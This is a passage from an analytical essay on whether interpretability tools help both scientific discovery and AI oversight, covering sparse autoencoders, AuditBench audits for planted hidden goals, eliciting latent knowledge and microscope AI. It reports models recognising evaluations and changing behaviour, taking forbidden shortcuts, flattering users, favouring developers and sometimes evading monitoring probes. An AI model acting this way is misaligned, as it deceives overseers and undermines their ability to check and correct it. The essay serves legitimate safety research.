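The awareness also rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with great autonomy and discovering unethical information, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Auditors most need realistic tests in these situations. In June, Anthropic reported that the activations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this distinction had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

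By November 2026, the share of transcripts showing evaluation awareness had risen further. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was linked to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for not estimating how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

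A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result is tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the model works out for itself that it is being tested. But it measures the effect on behaviour without access to activations.

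### Should safety depend on reading models?

In April 2025, Amodei argued that developers urgently need to be able to see inside their models. Because a deceptive model will give reassuring answers, he wrote, testing its answers is a little like asking a suspected terrorist whether they are one. He wanted a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, but thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

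By his own figures, much work remained. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, and 30 million is about 3% of a billion.

Neel Nanda, a founder of mechanistic interpretability who works at Google DeepMind, once shared the view that interpretability was the way to reliable safeguards, but he now rejects it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he accepts that a clever model could fake its behaviour, but complains of an "isolated demand for rigor", in which people hold behavioural tests to a very high standard and then assume that interpretability will meet it. In his view, SAEs have errors too, and researchers often have no known correct answer to check their interpretations against.

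Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect defences, because its errors are likely to differ from those of other methods. Those methods include reading the model's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so that the model continues as if it had decided it wasn't being tested, and questioning many copies of the model to look for inconsistencies. *AuditBench*'s results fit this view fairly well. Behavioural tools did best overall, but a sparse autoencoder helped the auditing agent find an attitude to regulation that it usually missed with chat alone.

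One reply to Nanda's post defends internal evidence by arguing that companies train their assistants intensively to sound friendly, while researchers who plant behaviours put much less effort into the model's public manner. Behavioural methods may therefore work better in experiments than on a real product, whose activations could be a better guide than its words. This is a serious objection to taking the table of results at face value. *AuditBench* partly answers it by training its models not to confess. The behavioural tools' advantage shrank, but the tools that read activations did not overtake them. When models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

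Training can also make internal readings less reliable, so an advantage that activations have today may not last.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fit in a paragraph. An explanation that short must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

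Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in the field. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and their account of it became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns spread over many neurons, such as a direction for honesty, and use them to control the model, which they call a top-down approach.

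Their point about unusual cases applies to an auditor, who may be looking for a goal that affects one conversation in a million. Their point about length is less convincing. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model favours Anthropic researchers does not need an explanation of the whole model, just as the mathematicians did not need an account of every weight in the knot network. The top-down approach also has not clearly done better at audits. The honesty vector in *AuditBench*, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, reduced the agent's success rate by 13 percentage points. But a similar vector, made from prompts that elicit confessions, was one of the two best tools that used activations.

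Amodei and Nanda disagree partly because they apply different standards. Amodei wants a scan that catches most problems, and every improvement brings that closer. Nanda asks whether any method could justify high confidence that a very capable model is not deceiving people, and suggests roughly defining high confidence as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A tool could therefore be well worth having by Amodei's standard and still fall far short of Nanda's.

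### When an audit finds nothing

An auditor who finds a hidden goal can confirm it by getting the model to act on it. If she finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal or she may have missed it. How much a clean result should reassure her depends on how often the audit would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit and $s$ the chance that the audit finds one that exists. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then

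$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

The table below uses success rates from *AuditBench* and an invented starting probability of 10%.

| Audit | Chance of finding the goal | Probability of a goal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Average tool, easiest group of models | 51.3% | 5.1% |
| Best tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 1.5% |

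On the hardest models, an audit that finds nothing barely changes the probability that the model has such a goal. The audit would have to find about 99.1% of such goals to lower that probability to 0.1%.

Repeating an audit with the same tool helps less than it might seem, because the runs share the tool's blind spots. If each run had a 22.2% chance of success and the runs were independent, 16 runs would all miss the goal only about 2% of the time. But an auditor could run the SAE tool many more times on the model that favours Anthropic researchers, with the same 50 questions, and still learn nothing about the favouritism. A different kind of tool would be more useful than another run, which is why Nanda wants several kinds.

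These success rates also come from planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than goals that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that they added each behaviour to their models in a short extra round of training. Earlier research found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. Nobody has a collection of models with known natural goals, so nobody can calculate $s$ for them.

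One reply to Nanda proposes that an auditor who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, where any deception would have to be. A sceptic answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the small parts of models they try to explain. Another objection is that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information missing from its labels, such as the exact strength of each feature, so the part people think they understand might still contain something harmful.

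In practice, developers argue indirectly that misalignment is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe, unknown misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases four arguments for this on experience with previous models, experience with models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, an examination of the training process, and tests on the model itself. Internal evidence is only part of the fourth argument. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

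Outside reviewers have been less confident. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier report on Opus 4.6 and gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals. METR's main concern was that a tempting scenario reveals less if the model can recognise it as artificial. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the AI systems that judge Claude are mostly Claude models themselves, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

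By the start of September 2026, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change was therefore based on how models had behaved rather than on readings of their activations.

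## Whether progress on one aim helps the other

Protein researchers and auditors use many of the same tools, so progress on one aim might help the other. A method invented for extraction could work for oversight, or vice versa. A method's success at one could also be a reason to trust it for the other. What people learn from models about chess or biology could also help them oversee models that know more than they do. There is good evidence that methods carry over, but much less for the other two kinds of help.

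### Methods that moved from language models to biology

Researchers developed today's SAEs mainly to understand language models, and biologists began using them within about a year. When Goodfire studied Evo 2, it applied techniques it had developed on the language model Llama 3. It used a type of SAE called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature activations across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. This allows a complicated stretch of DNA to be represented with more features than a simple one.

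Evo 2 did differ from Goodfire's language models in some ways. Its most interesting features were later, in layer 26 of 32. Steering was also considerably harder, and Goodfire reported only early signs of success. Steering would be especially useful in Evo 2, because nobody can tell a DNA model in words what to produce.

Labelling features was also difficult, because DNA is as hard to read as a protein sequence. The Evo 2 team therefore started from concepts the model had probably learned, such as protein-coding regions. As Mukherjee explains, they averaged each of the SAE's 32,768 features over coding regions, subtracted its average over non-coding regions, and kept the ten or so features with the largest differences. Mukherjee suggests using the same procedure to find features for unsafe code in language models. That would bring a method back from biology, but it is only a suggestion so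 far, and subtracting averages was already common in work on language models.

The AlphaZero study's comparison of better and worse lines of play also has a close relative in language-model research. Two examples that differ in the property of interest are called a *contrast pair*. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used contrast pairs to look for a direction representing truth in language models, without telling the probe which statements were true. They paired each statement with its negation and trained the probe to minimise

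$$(p^{+} + p^{-} - 1)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the statement and to its negation. The first term makes the two add up to 1, because exactly one of them should be true. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Logic supplies the training signal here, as AlphaZero's search did in chess, so neither method needs people to label examples.

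The resemblance shows that one idea suits both aims, but not that either project improved the other. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) is a clearer case of borrowing because it combines SAEs from language-model research with the AlphaZero study's approach of looking for concepts in sequences of moves.

### Are scientific models good places to test a method?

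Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that scientific models make an excellent test bed for new interpretability methods. These models usually learn from measurements of the physical world, which provides "ground truth we can benchmark against". Many are also better than people at one narrow task, so their internal representations should be complex enough to challenge the methods.

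However, biology provides ground truth about proteins, not about ESM-2. *InterPLM*'s SAE had features for 143 of 433 concepts in the database. The SAE may have missed the other 290, or ESM-2 may never have learned them, and we cannot tell which from the database. A match is therefore informative, but a missing feature is hard to interpret. This makes biology least helpful for measuring how much a method misses, which is what an auditor mostly needs to know.

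Board games make it easier to tell whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has missed something the network represents. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network of the same type as a language model on transcripts of Othello games, without giving it the rules or the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on that network and a similar one trained on 16 million human chess games. Earlier researchers had used probes to read the positions of the pieces from both networks, so if an SAE has no feature for a knight on f3, the SAE is probably at fault.

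Karvonen and colleagues listed the 768 combinations of chess piece and square, along with strategic properties such as pins, which they chose partly from the earlier work on AlphaZero. They then scored each SAE by its *coverage*:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{f} F_1(f; g)$$

Here $G$ is the list of properties, and $F_1(f; g)$ measures how well feature $f$ detects property $g$, as it did for protein features. An SAE scores 1 only if it has a perfect detector for every property on the list. But it could score 1 and still lack features for properties the researchers had not thought to include, which is what worries an auditor.

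They used these scores to develop a new way of training SAEs, called *p-annealing*, which shrinks active features less than the usual penalty does. It uses the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i^{\,p}$$

and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. When $p$ is 1, an entry of 4 costs four times as much as an entry of 1. When $p$ is 0.2, it costs only 1.3 times as much, so shrinking it saves little. Starting with a low $p$ tends to leave the SAE stuck in a poor solution, which is why the change is gradual. On the game networks, p-annealing did about as well as a more expensive design.

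The method then went back to ordinary language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists it among the seven types of SAE in SAEBench, a standard collection trained on the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. *CE-Bench* (2025) compared six types on Gemma-2-2B and found that p-annealing and top-k SAEs consistently had the most interpretable features. (It left out a seventh type, Matryoshka, which SAEBench ranks highest.)

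This is a documented case of a method being used first on a chess network and then on language models, but the chess network was itself a small language model, and nobody was using it to learn about chess. The case supports testing methods where the answers are known. It doesn't show that discovering something about proteins improves audits. No comparable case from a protein or genome model appears to have been published.

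Results from a test bed with known answers may not carry over to other models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that an Othello network has far more features active at once than a language model. SAEs can be very sensitive to this number. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. The best SAE settings for an Othello network may therefore work poorly on a chat assistant.

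Goodfire's newer methods apply to both kinds of model from the start. In *Thinking in Silico*, an August 2026 interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes features that form curves instead of single directions. A language model may represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Pushing its activations in a straight line from Monday to Friday moves them through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day, so following the circle works much better. Following curves also let Goodfire control the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein. The same tools evidently work for proteins and language, though controlling a protein's shape still falls far short of finding a hidden goal.

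### A task on which SAEs lost to a simple probe

Success at extraction does not seem to be a good reason to trust a method for oversight, since SAEs have done well at the first but not the second. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing them on a practical oversight task, detecting when a user is asking a chat model for help with something harmful.

The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The test prompts also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

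The team expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to do especially well on the new prompts. If each feature stood for a real concept, such a classifier should be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar prompts held back for validation, and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single SAE feature could not properly separate even the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

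Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. Someone who checked the SAE only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

Smith and colleagues could not say why the features did so badly. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, or a single concept that the SAE failed to learn. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and made research on them a lower priority. They recommended simple probes as a way to monitor models with little compute.

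SAEs did help them find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. A classifier that relied on question marks would have been using a shortcut, as the COVID-19 detectors did. But the researchers thought they could have found the flaw with simpler methods, given more time.

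In a post about detecting personal information for the company Rakuten, Goodfire objects that tests with clean labels and little change between training and use may understate how well SAEs perform. That may be true of some comparisons, but the objection is weak here because Smith and colleagues deliberately changed the prompts, and the SAE did worst on the changed ones.

### Finding the unknown and acting on the known

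*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why SAEs look good in some studies and poor in others. Results were poor when researchers used an SAE to detect a concept they had already chosen, or to steer a model towards it, and good when they did not know which concept they wanted and the SAE helped them find it.

The poor results extend well beyond harmful intent. Peng and colleagues cite one comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, in which SAE features gave no advantage over the original activations. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with an SAE. Their explanation of the first result is sensible. An SAE's features are calculated from the activation, so they cannot contain more information about the concept than the activation does. An SAE does give researchers thousands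 of candidate concepts to search.

Their main example of a good result is their own method for generating hypotheses, described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). To study what makes people click on a headline, for instance, they used a language model to turn each headline into a list of 1,536 numbers, trained an SAE on the lists, and selected the features that best predicted clicks. Another language model then described each feature in words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

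The description is the hypothesis, so it has to predict clicks as well as the feature does. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the description can lose. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that activate feature $Z$ and texts that do not. Let $S(\hat Z)$ be the same difference for texts that do and do not fit the description. Then

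$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures the mismatch between feature and description. If the feature and the description are both rare, and each is present at least 90% of the time when the other is, $\delta$ is only a little over 0.1. A feature with a difference of 0.30 would then guarantee a difference of about 0.19 for the description.

The researchers tried the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the other methods. Some were new even though other researchers had already studied the headlines and speeches in detail. Economists have been less impressed by the content. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) calls the hypotheses "more intuitive than surprising" and says the method's value is that it makes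 the search systematic. For example, one hypothesis was that Republicans talk more about illegal immigration, which was already well known.

Errors in the SAE do limited damage here. If a feature misses half the headlines that express surprise, a researcher can have a language model label every headline for surprise and test the hypothesis on those labels. She no longer needs the SAE, just as the mathematicians no longer needed their network once they had a conjecture to prove. But if a company uses an unreliable feature to block harmful requests, it lets through every one the feature misses.

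Peng and colleagues include auditing, a safety task, among the promising uses of SAEs. An auditor, like a scientist, has to look for things that nobody has named. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar method to data about language models. It compares how often each feature appears in two sets of texts, which can be the answers of two models. It keeps up to 200 features whose frequencies differ by more than 3 percentage points, then uses a language model to turn them into hypotheses about how the sets differ.

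Such comparisons can find things an overseer would want to know. Peng and colleagues describe a study of the human ratings that developers use to train chat assistants. It found that raters often preferred toxic answers. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) examines model internals by comparing SAE features across a panel of models.

Success with headlines is therefore some reason to expect that SAEs can give an auditor useful ideas, as one did for the model in *AuditBench* that was sceptical of regulation. But it is no reason to trust an audit that finds nothing, because Movva and colleagues counted the good hypotheses their method produced on the real data and had no way to count those it missed.

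Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind later reached a similar view of SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges methods by their performance on measurable tasks connected to safety. His main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the model at first showed no misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the simple direction, but Nanda's team still considers them useful for finding things that nobody expected.

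Research in 2026 has not overturned this view. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison of ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from the original activations scored 84.5, while one calculated from SAE features scored 42.3. The two edits were made in different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. The survey also distinguishes four claims that are easily confused: that an SAE has recovered the right features, that the descriptions of those features are accurate, that the model uses the features as described, and that the features are useful for a task. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another. The headline study, for example, supports the last claim but did not test whether any model uses the features.

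### Overseeing a model that knows more than people

The best argument that extraction will help oversight is that overseers may be unable to tell whether a future model's plans are safe if the model understands something they do not. The problem of getting such a model to reveal what it knows, when people cannot check the answer, is called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, introduced the problem in 2021 with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system's activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone. But people who grade the system's answers by looking at the footage will mark "the diamond is safe" as correct, so training can teach the system to give answers that match what people would believe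 instead of the information in its activations.

An ordinary probe has the same weakness, because it learns from human labels. If the theft used a technique that people have no concept for, an auditor might see the relevant feature activate and not know what it meant. She would first have to learn the concept from the model. The grandmasters did something like this with AlphaZero, whose concepts came from its own search rather than from human labels. Burns has argued that methods without human labels should keep working on systems that surpass people.

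This is a good reason to study how people learn from models, but the chess result does little to solve the problem. Burns's formula shows one difficulty. In the vault, a direction that represents what a person watching the camera would believe gives "the diamond is safe" a probability of 1 and its negation 0, which satisfies the formula perfectly. A direction that represents the truth also satisfies it, and nothing in the formula favours either. In chess, by contrast, players can test an idea on the board.

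An overseer also cannot be as selective as the chess researchers, who discarded nearly all their candidates, because a concept that is hard to teach may be the one the overseer needs. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Nanda suggested that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by if they combine it with other methods. That rate would serve a chess player well, but an overseer who relied on it alone would miss a given concept on roughly one occasion in five, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81.

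AlphaZero had no way to react to being studied, and nobody retrained it to make its concepts look better. But developers can train a chat assistant on the same probe readings they use to monitor it. Balsam says that in experiments of this kind, models have sometimes evaded the probe, but not always. He thinks monitoring will be much harder to rely on if future models keep learning after release.

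Finally, extracting a model's knowledge is different from identifying its goals. Researchers studying AlphaZero did not have to look for its goal, because its training rewarded winning at chess. In *AuditBench*, however, auditors often failed to discover that a model was flattering its users or favouring Anthropic's researchers. They already understood flattery and favouritism, so learning new concepts from those models would not have helped.

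Domain knowledge should help more when the danger comes from the domain itself. To oversee a model that designs proteins, people need to know which proteins could cause harm, and the model may contain information about this that biologists lack. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a one-day event at Goodfire produced state-of-the-art, though niche, classifiers for detecting biological risks in protein models. These classifiers use scientific knowledge inside a model to help oversee it, but they address how people might misuse the model rather than any goal the model itself might have.

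| Component | Use in extraction | Use in oversight | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Suggesting features and hypotheses to test | Suggesting behaviours to investigate | Good for suggestions, poor for detecting harmful intent |
| Contrast pairs | Finding AlphaZero's concepts | Finding directions for truth or honesty | The same idea works in both, but a direction can represent something other than its name |
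| Linear probes | Finding known concepts in chess networks | Monitoring for known dangers | Strong when good labels exist |
| Interventions | Checking whether a model uses a feature | Suppressing awareness of being tested | Used in both, though steering Evo 2 proved harder than steering language models |
| Test beds with known answers | Board games with known positions | Improving methods before an audit | P-annealing went from board games to language models |
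| Outside checks | Proofs and laboratory experiments | Planted objectives | Weak, because a real model's goals have no answer key |
| New domain concepts | Teaching grandmasters | Understanding models that know more than people | Mostly argument, with early results on biological risk |

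## Learning from a model instead of deploying it

Extraction might also make AI safer by reducing the need to deploy it. If people could learn what a capable model has discovered by examining it, they would not have to let it act, and a model with a hidden goal could do much less harm. Sharkey and colleagues include this idea, called *microscope AI*, among the goals of interpretability.

Evan Hubinger described the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a forum post based on long discussions with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Olah's example was Google Translate. Users normally type in a sentence and get back a translation, but a microscope would give a linguist access to everything the network has learned about the two languages.

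Hubinger later set out the proposal in two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). First, developers train a model to predict data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it performs no *optimisation* (a search through options for the one that best serves some goal). Then they use the tools to find out what the model has learned, and people decide what to do with that knowledge.

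### Why a predictor might be safer than an agent

An agent has to account for the effects of its actions. To vacuum a floor, a robot has to predict where its motors will take it. A chat assistant rewarded for high ratings can score better by predicting how people will react to its answers, and a system that predicts reactions well could use those predictions to manipulate people.

Training a protein model creates no such pressure. ESM-2 is scored on how well it predicts masked amino acids, and nothing a biologist later does with a prediction changes that score. Nobody has to reward the model for seeming helpful either, because the biologist can ignore its predictions and study its activations. Such a model doesn't need to represent the consequences of its outputs, and if it doesn't, it can't choose outputs to bring those consequences about.

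This is a good argument if the model is only a predictor. The proposal also assumes that people can read the model in enough depth, and that people with the extracted knowledge can compete with agents that act for themselves.

### Prediction can require planning

A network can learn to search even if developers train it only to predict. Suppose the training data record the choices of someone who always picks the best option. In situation $x$, the recorded choice is

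$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a U(x, a)$$

where $U$ scores each option $a$. To predict $a^*(x)$ in new situations, the network has to work out the best option or approximate it with rules of thumb. Hubinger makes a similar point about questions. A model of the world that can answer "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x?" probably runs some kind of optimisation to do so.

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, is trained to predict which moves a search will choose, and Jenner and colleagues found that its network had learned to look ahead on its own. A strict ban on optimisation might therefore rule out the kind of network from which grandmasters learned new ideas, even though Leela's look-ahead poses no threat because it concerns only chess moves.

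A more sensible rule would ban only optimisation aimed at influencing people. To apply it, developers would have to find any search process inside the model and work out its purpose, which means identifying the model's goals. Microscope AI therefore depends on oversight and cannot replace it.

A model with a goal could in principle do harm even if nobody deploys it. Microscope AI is meant to inform important decisions, and once people act on what they read in a model's activations, those activations are effectively an output. A model that had a goal and represented this fact could influence people through what they read. This threat is theoretical, and ordinary prediction training does not reward such influence. Hubinger cites an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano that deceptive optimisation might appear in the limit of perfect prediction, but he adds that no computer can reach that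 limit, so real models may not have the problem.

Checking for optimisation hardly matters for today's protein models, because they learn from amino acid sequences and have no information about the people studying them. It matters much more for a model that knows enough about people and institutions to advise a government. Hubinger suggests that modelling agents such as humans makes a model more likely to become an agent itself. Developers would also have to detect the optimisation before the model could hide it.

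Hubinger's overview includes a narrower proposal, *STEM AI*, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that its computation covers nothing else. A model trained on little information about people should be worse at deceiving them. It could still be dangerous, because a model limited to engineering could design another AI system that reasons about people. The restriction also limits what people can learn from the model. A protein-folding model could be very valuable to medicine, but it would not help with foreign policy decisions.

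### How much of a model people would have to read

Olah was more optimistic than most safety researchers about understanding neural networks. He compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, but he expected it to be faithful and understandable.

He also expected readability to change as models improved. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because, in his view, they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. Better models have clearer concepts. His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older image classifier. Around human-level performance, he thought, models would become harder to interpret again because their concepts, though still clear, would be unfamiliar to people.

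Evidence since then has been mixed. The reconstruction of InceptionV1's curve detectors supports his optimism, but it covers a small part of one network. Nanda's team at DeepMind has given up on reverse-engineering whole models. In the chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied, familiar concepts became harder to read in later layers, though this doesn't necessarily mean that unfamiliar ones replaced them.

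The two steps of microscope AI, learning from a model and checking it for dangerous optimisation, also require very different levels of understanding. Mathematicians needed only three of a network's inputs to find the natural slope, whereas checking for dangerous optimisation requires examining the whole model. Current tools are often good enough for learning something from a model, but nowhere near good enough for certifying that no component of it performs dangerous optimisation.

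Few people could work through millions of lines of reconstructed code, and biologists already leave much of the labelling of protein features to language models. Hubinger thought that AI assistance might let people keep reading models beyond the point where Olah expected them to become less readable. He may be right, but people would then have to trust the assistant's account. If the assistant is as capable as the model being studied, developers are still deploying a powerful model, which they were trying to avoid.

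### Competing with agents

Even in 2019, Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with agents. He thought interpretability could make AI safer in four ways, and he ranked pre-deployment audits first and microscopes last. He still thought a group with a large lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to build safe agents.

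Hubinger's overview is more specific about where people could keep up. Microscope AI would be little use for controlling a robot's fingers, or for making millions of decisions each too minor to justify hiring someone. But running a company or directing research involves relatively few decisions, each important. Having a person make them adds little to the cost, and some customers may prefer to deal with a person. People could also use what they learned to build safer systems for the remaining tasks.

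Agents have since moved into research, one of the more promising areas for using a model as a microscope. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Designing one used to take months. Specialised models have made this much faster, but experts still usually spend days or weeks coordinating them, and Anthropic has been investigating how much of the design work Claude can do. A biologist who studies the activations of a protein model may learn more about why a design binds, but a company that wants a drug may be satisfied with the design.

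The agents' advantage depends on how long it takes to test an idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs one day to propose a hypothesis, a team reading a model's activations needs ten, and the laboratory test takes 90. The total is 91 days with the agent and 100 with the team, a difference of about 10%. If a computer can test the idea in a minute, the team takes about ten times as long as the agent. Microscope AI should therefore be most competitive in slow experimental sciences and least competitive in mathematics and programming.

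### Could extraction speed up AI itself?

Knowledge about how networks work can help people build more powerful ones. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, which Elliot Mckernon wrote for the group Convergence Analysis from ideas by Justin Shovelain, makes this objection in detail. Its best evidence is that two papers on improving AI capabilities named Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, which their authors confirmed. (Induction heads are components that help a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text.)

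Another of Mckernon's examples is less convincing. DeepMind improved its language models after discovering how a model's size should grow with the computing power available, a result it used for Chinchilla. But DeepMind learned this by training models of different sizes and comparing their performance, so the example provides little evidence about the risks of looking inside them.

Olah accepted that interpretability probably speeds up AI, but thought the benefits would outweigh this. If understanding a network is a better way to improve it than automated trial and error, AI will advance faster, but developers will also know more about what they are building. If not, interpretability will do little to speed up AI and will still be useful for audits. Olah gave too little attention to the case in between, where researchers understand enough to make a model more capable but not enough to make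 it safe.

A stronger reply from supporters of scientific extraction is that they study narrow models. Learning where a protein binds magnesium does not help anyone build a better chat assistant. Mckernon also considers very specialised interpretability work less risky, citing the small network that learned clock arithmetic.

But this reply covers only the extracted knowledge, not the extraction methods. Researchers have adapted sparse autoencoders from language models to protein models, and p-annealing from board-game models to language models. A method invented for a narrow model could therefore help developers improve general ones. The model's subject also matters, because extracting knowledge from a narrow model trained on the results of AI experiments would directly speed up AI development.

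STEM AI has a related problem. A model of materials might lead to much better computer chips, which would make advanced AI easier to build. But the model would contain no information about people or what they want, so it could not help researchers make that AI safe.

Mckernon also argues that making AI readable to people is much safer than making it readable to other AI systems, which might use the information to improve themselves. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) deliberately makes models readable to AI systems, but these are models of data, not the language models that read them. It adapts properties that help people follow a model, such as having few active parts, so that language-model agents can use the model more effectively. This could help agents analyse scientific data, but it is unclear how well the paper's tests measure what a person would understand.

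### Asking the model to teach

A scientist might learn from a language model by talking with it instead of examining its activations. Been Kim, who distinguished interpretability for control from interpretability for science, develops this possibility with Neel Nanda and other colleagues in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025). They define *agentic interpretability* as a conversation over several turns in which the model actively helps a person understand it. The model keeps track of what the user knows and where the user is confused, and the user gradually comes to understand the model better. They call the usual approach of examining a model's internals *inspective*.

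They imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positions, and design puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player could ask why a move worked. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts could learn only from its moves, and nobody could tell them whether they had grasped the right idea.

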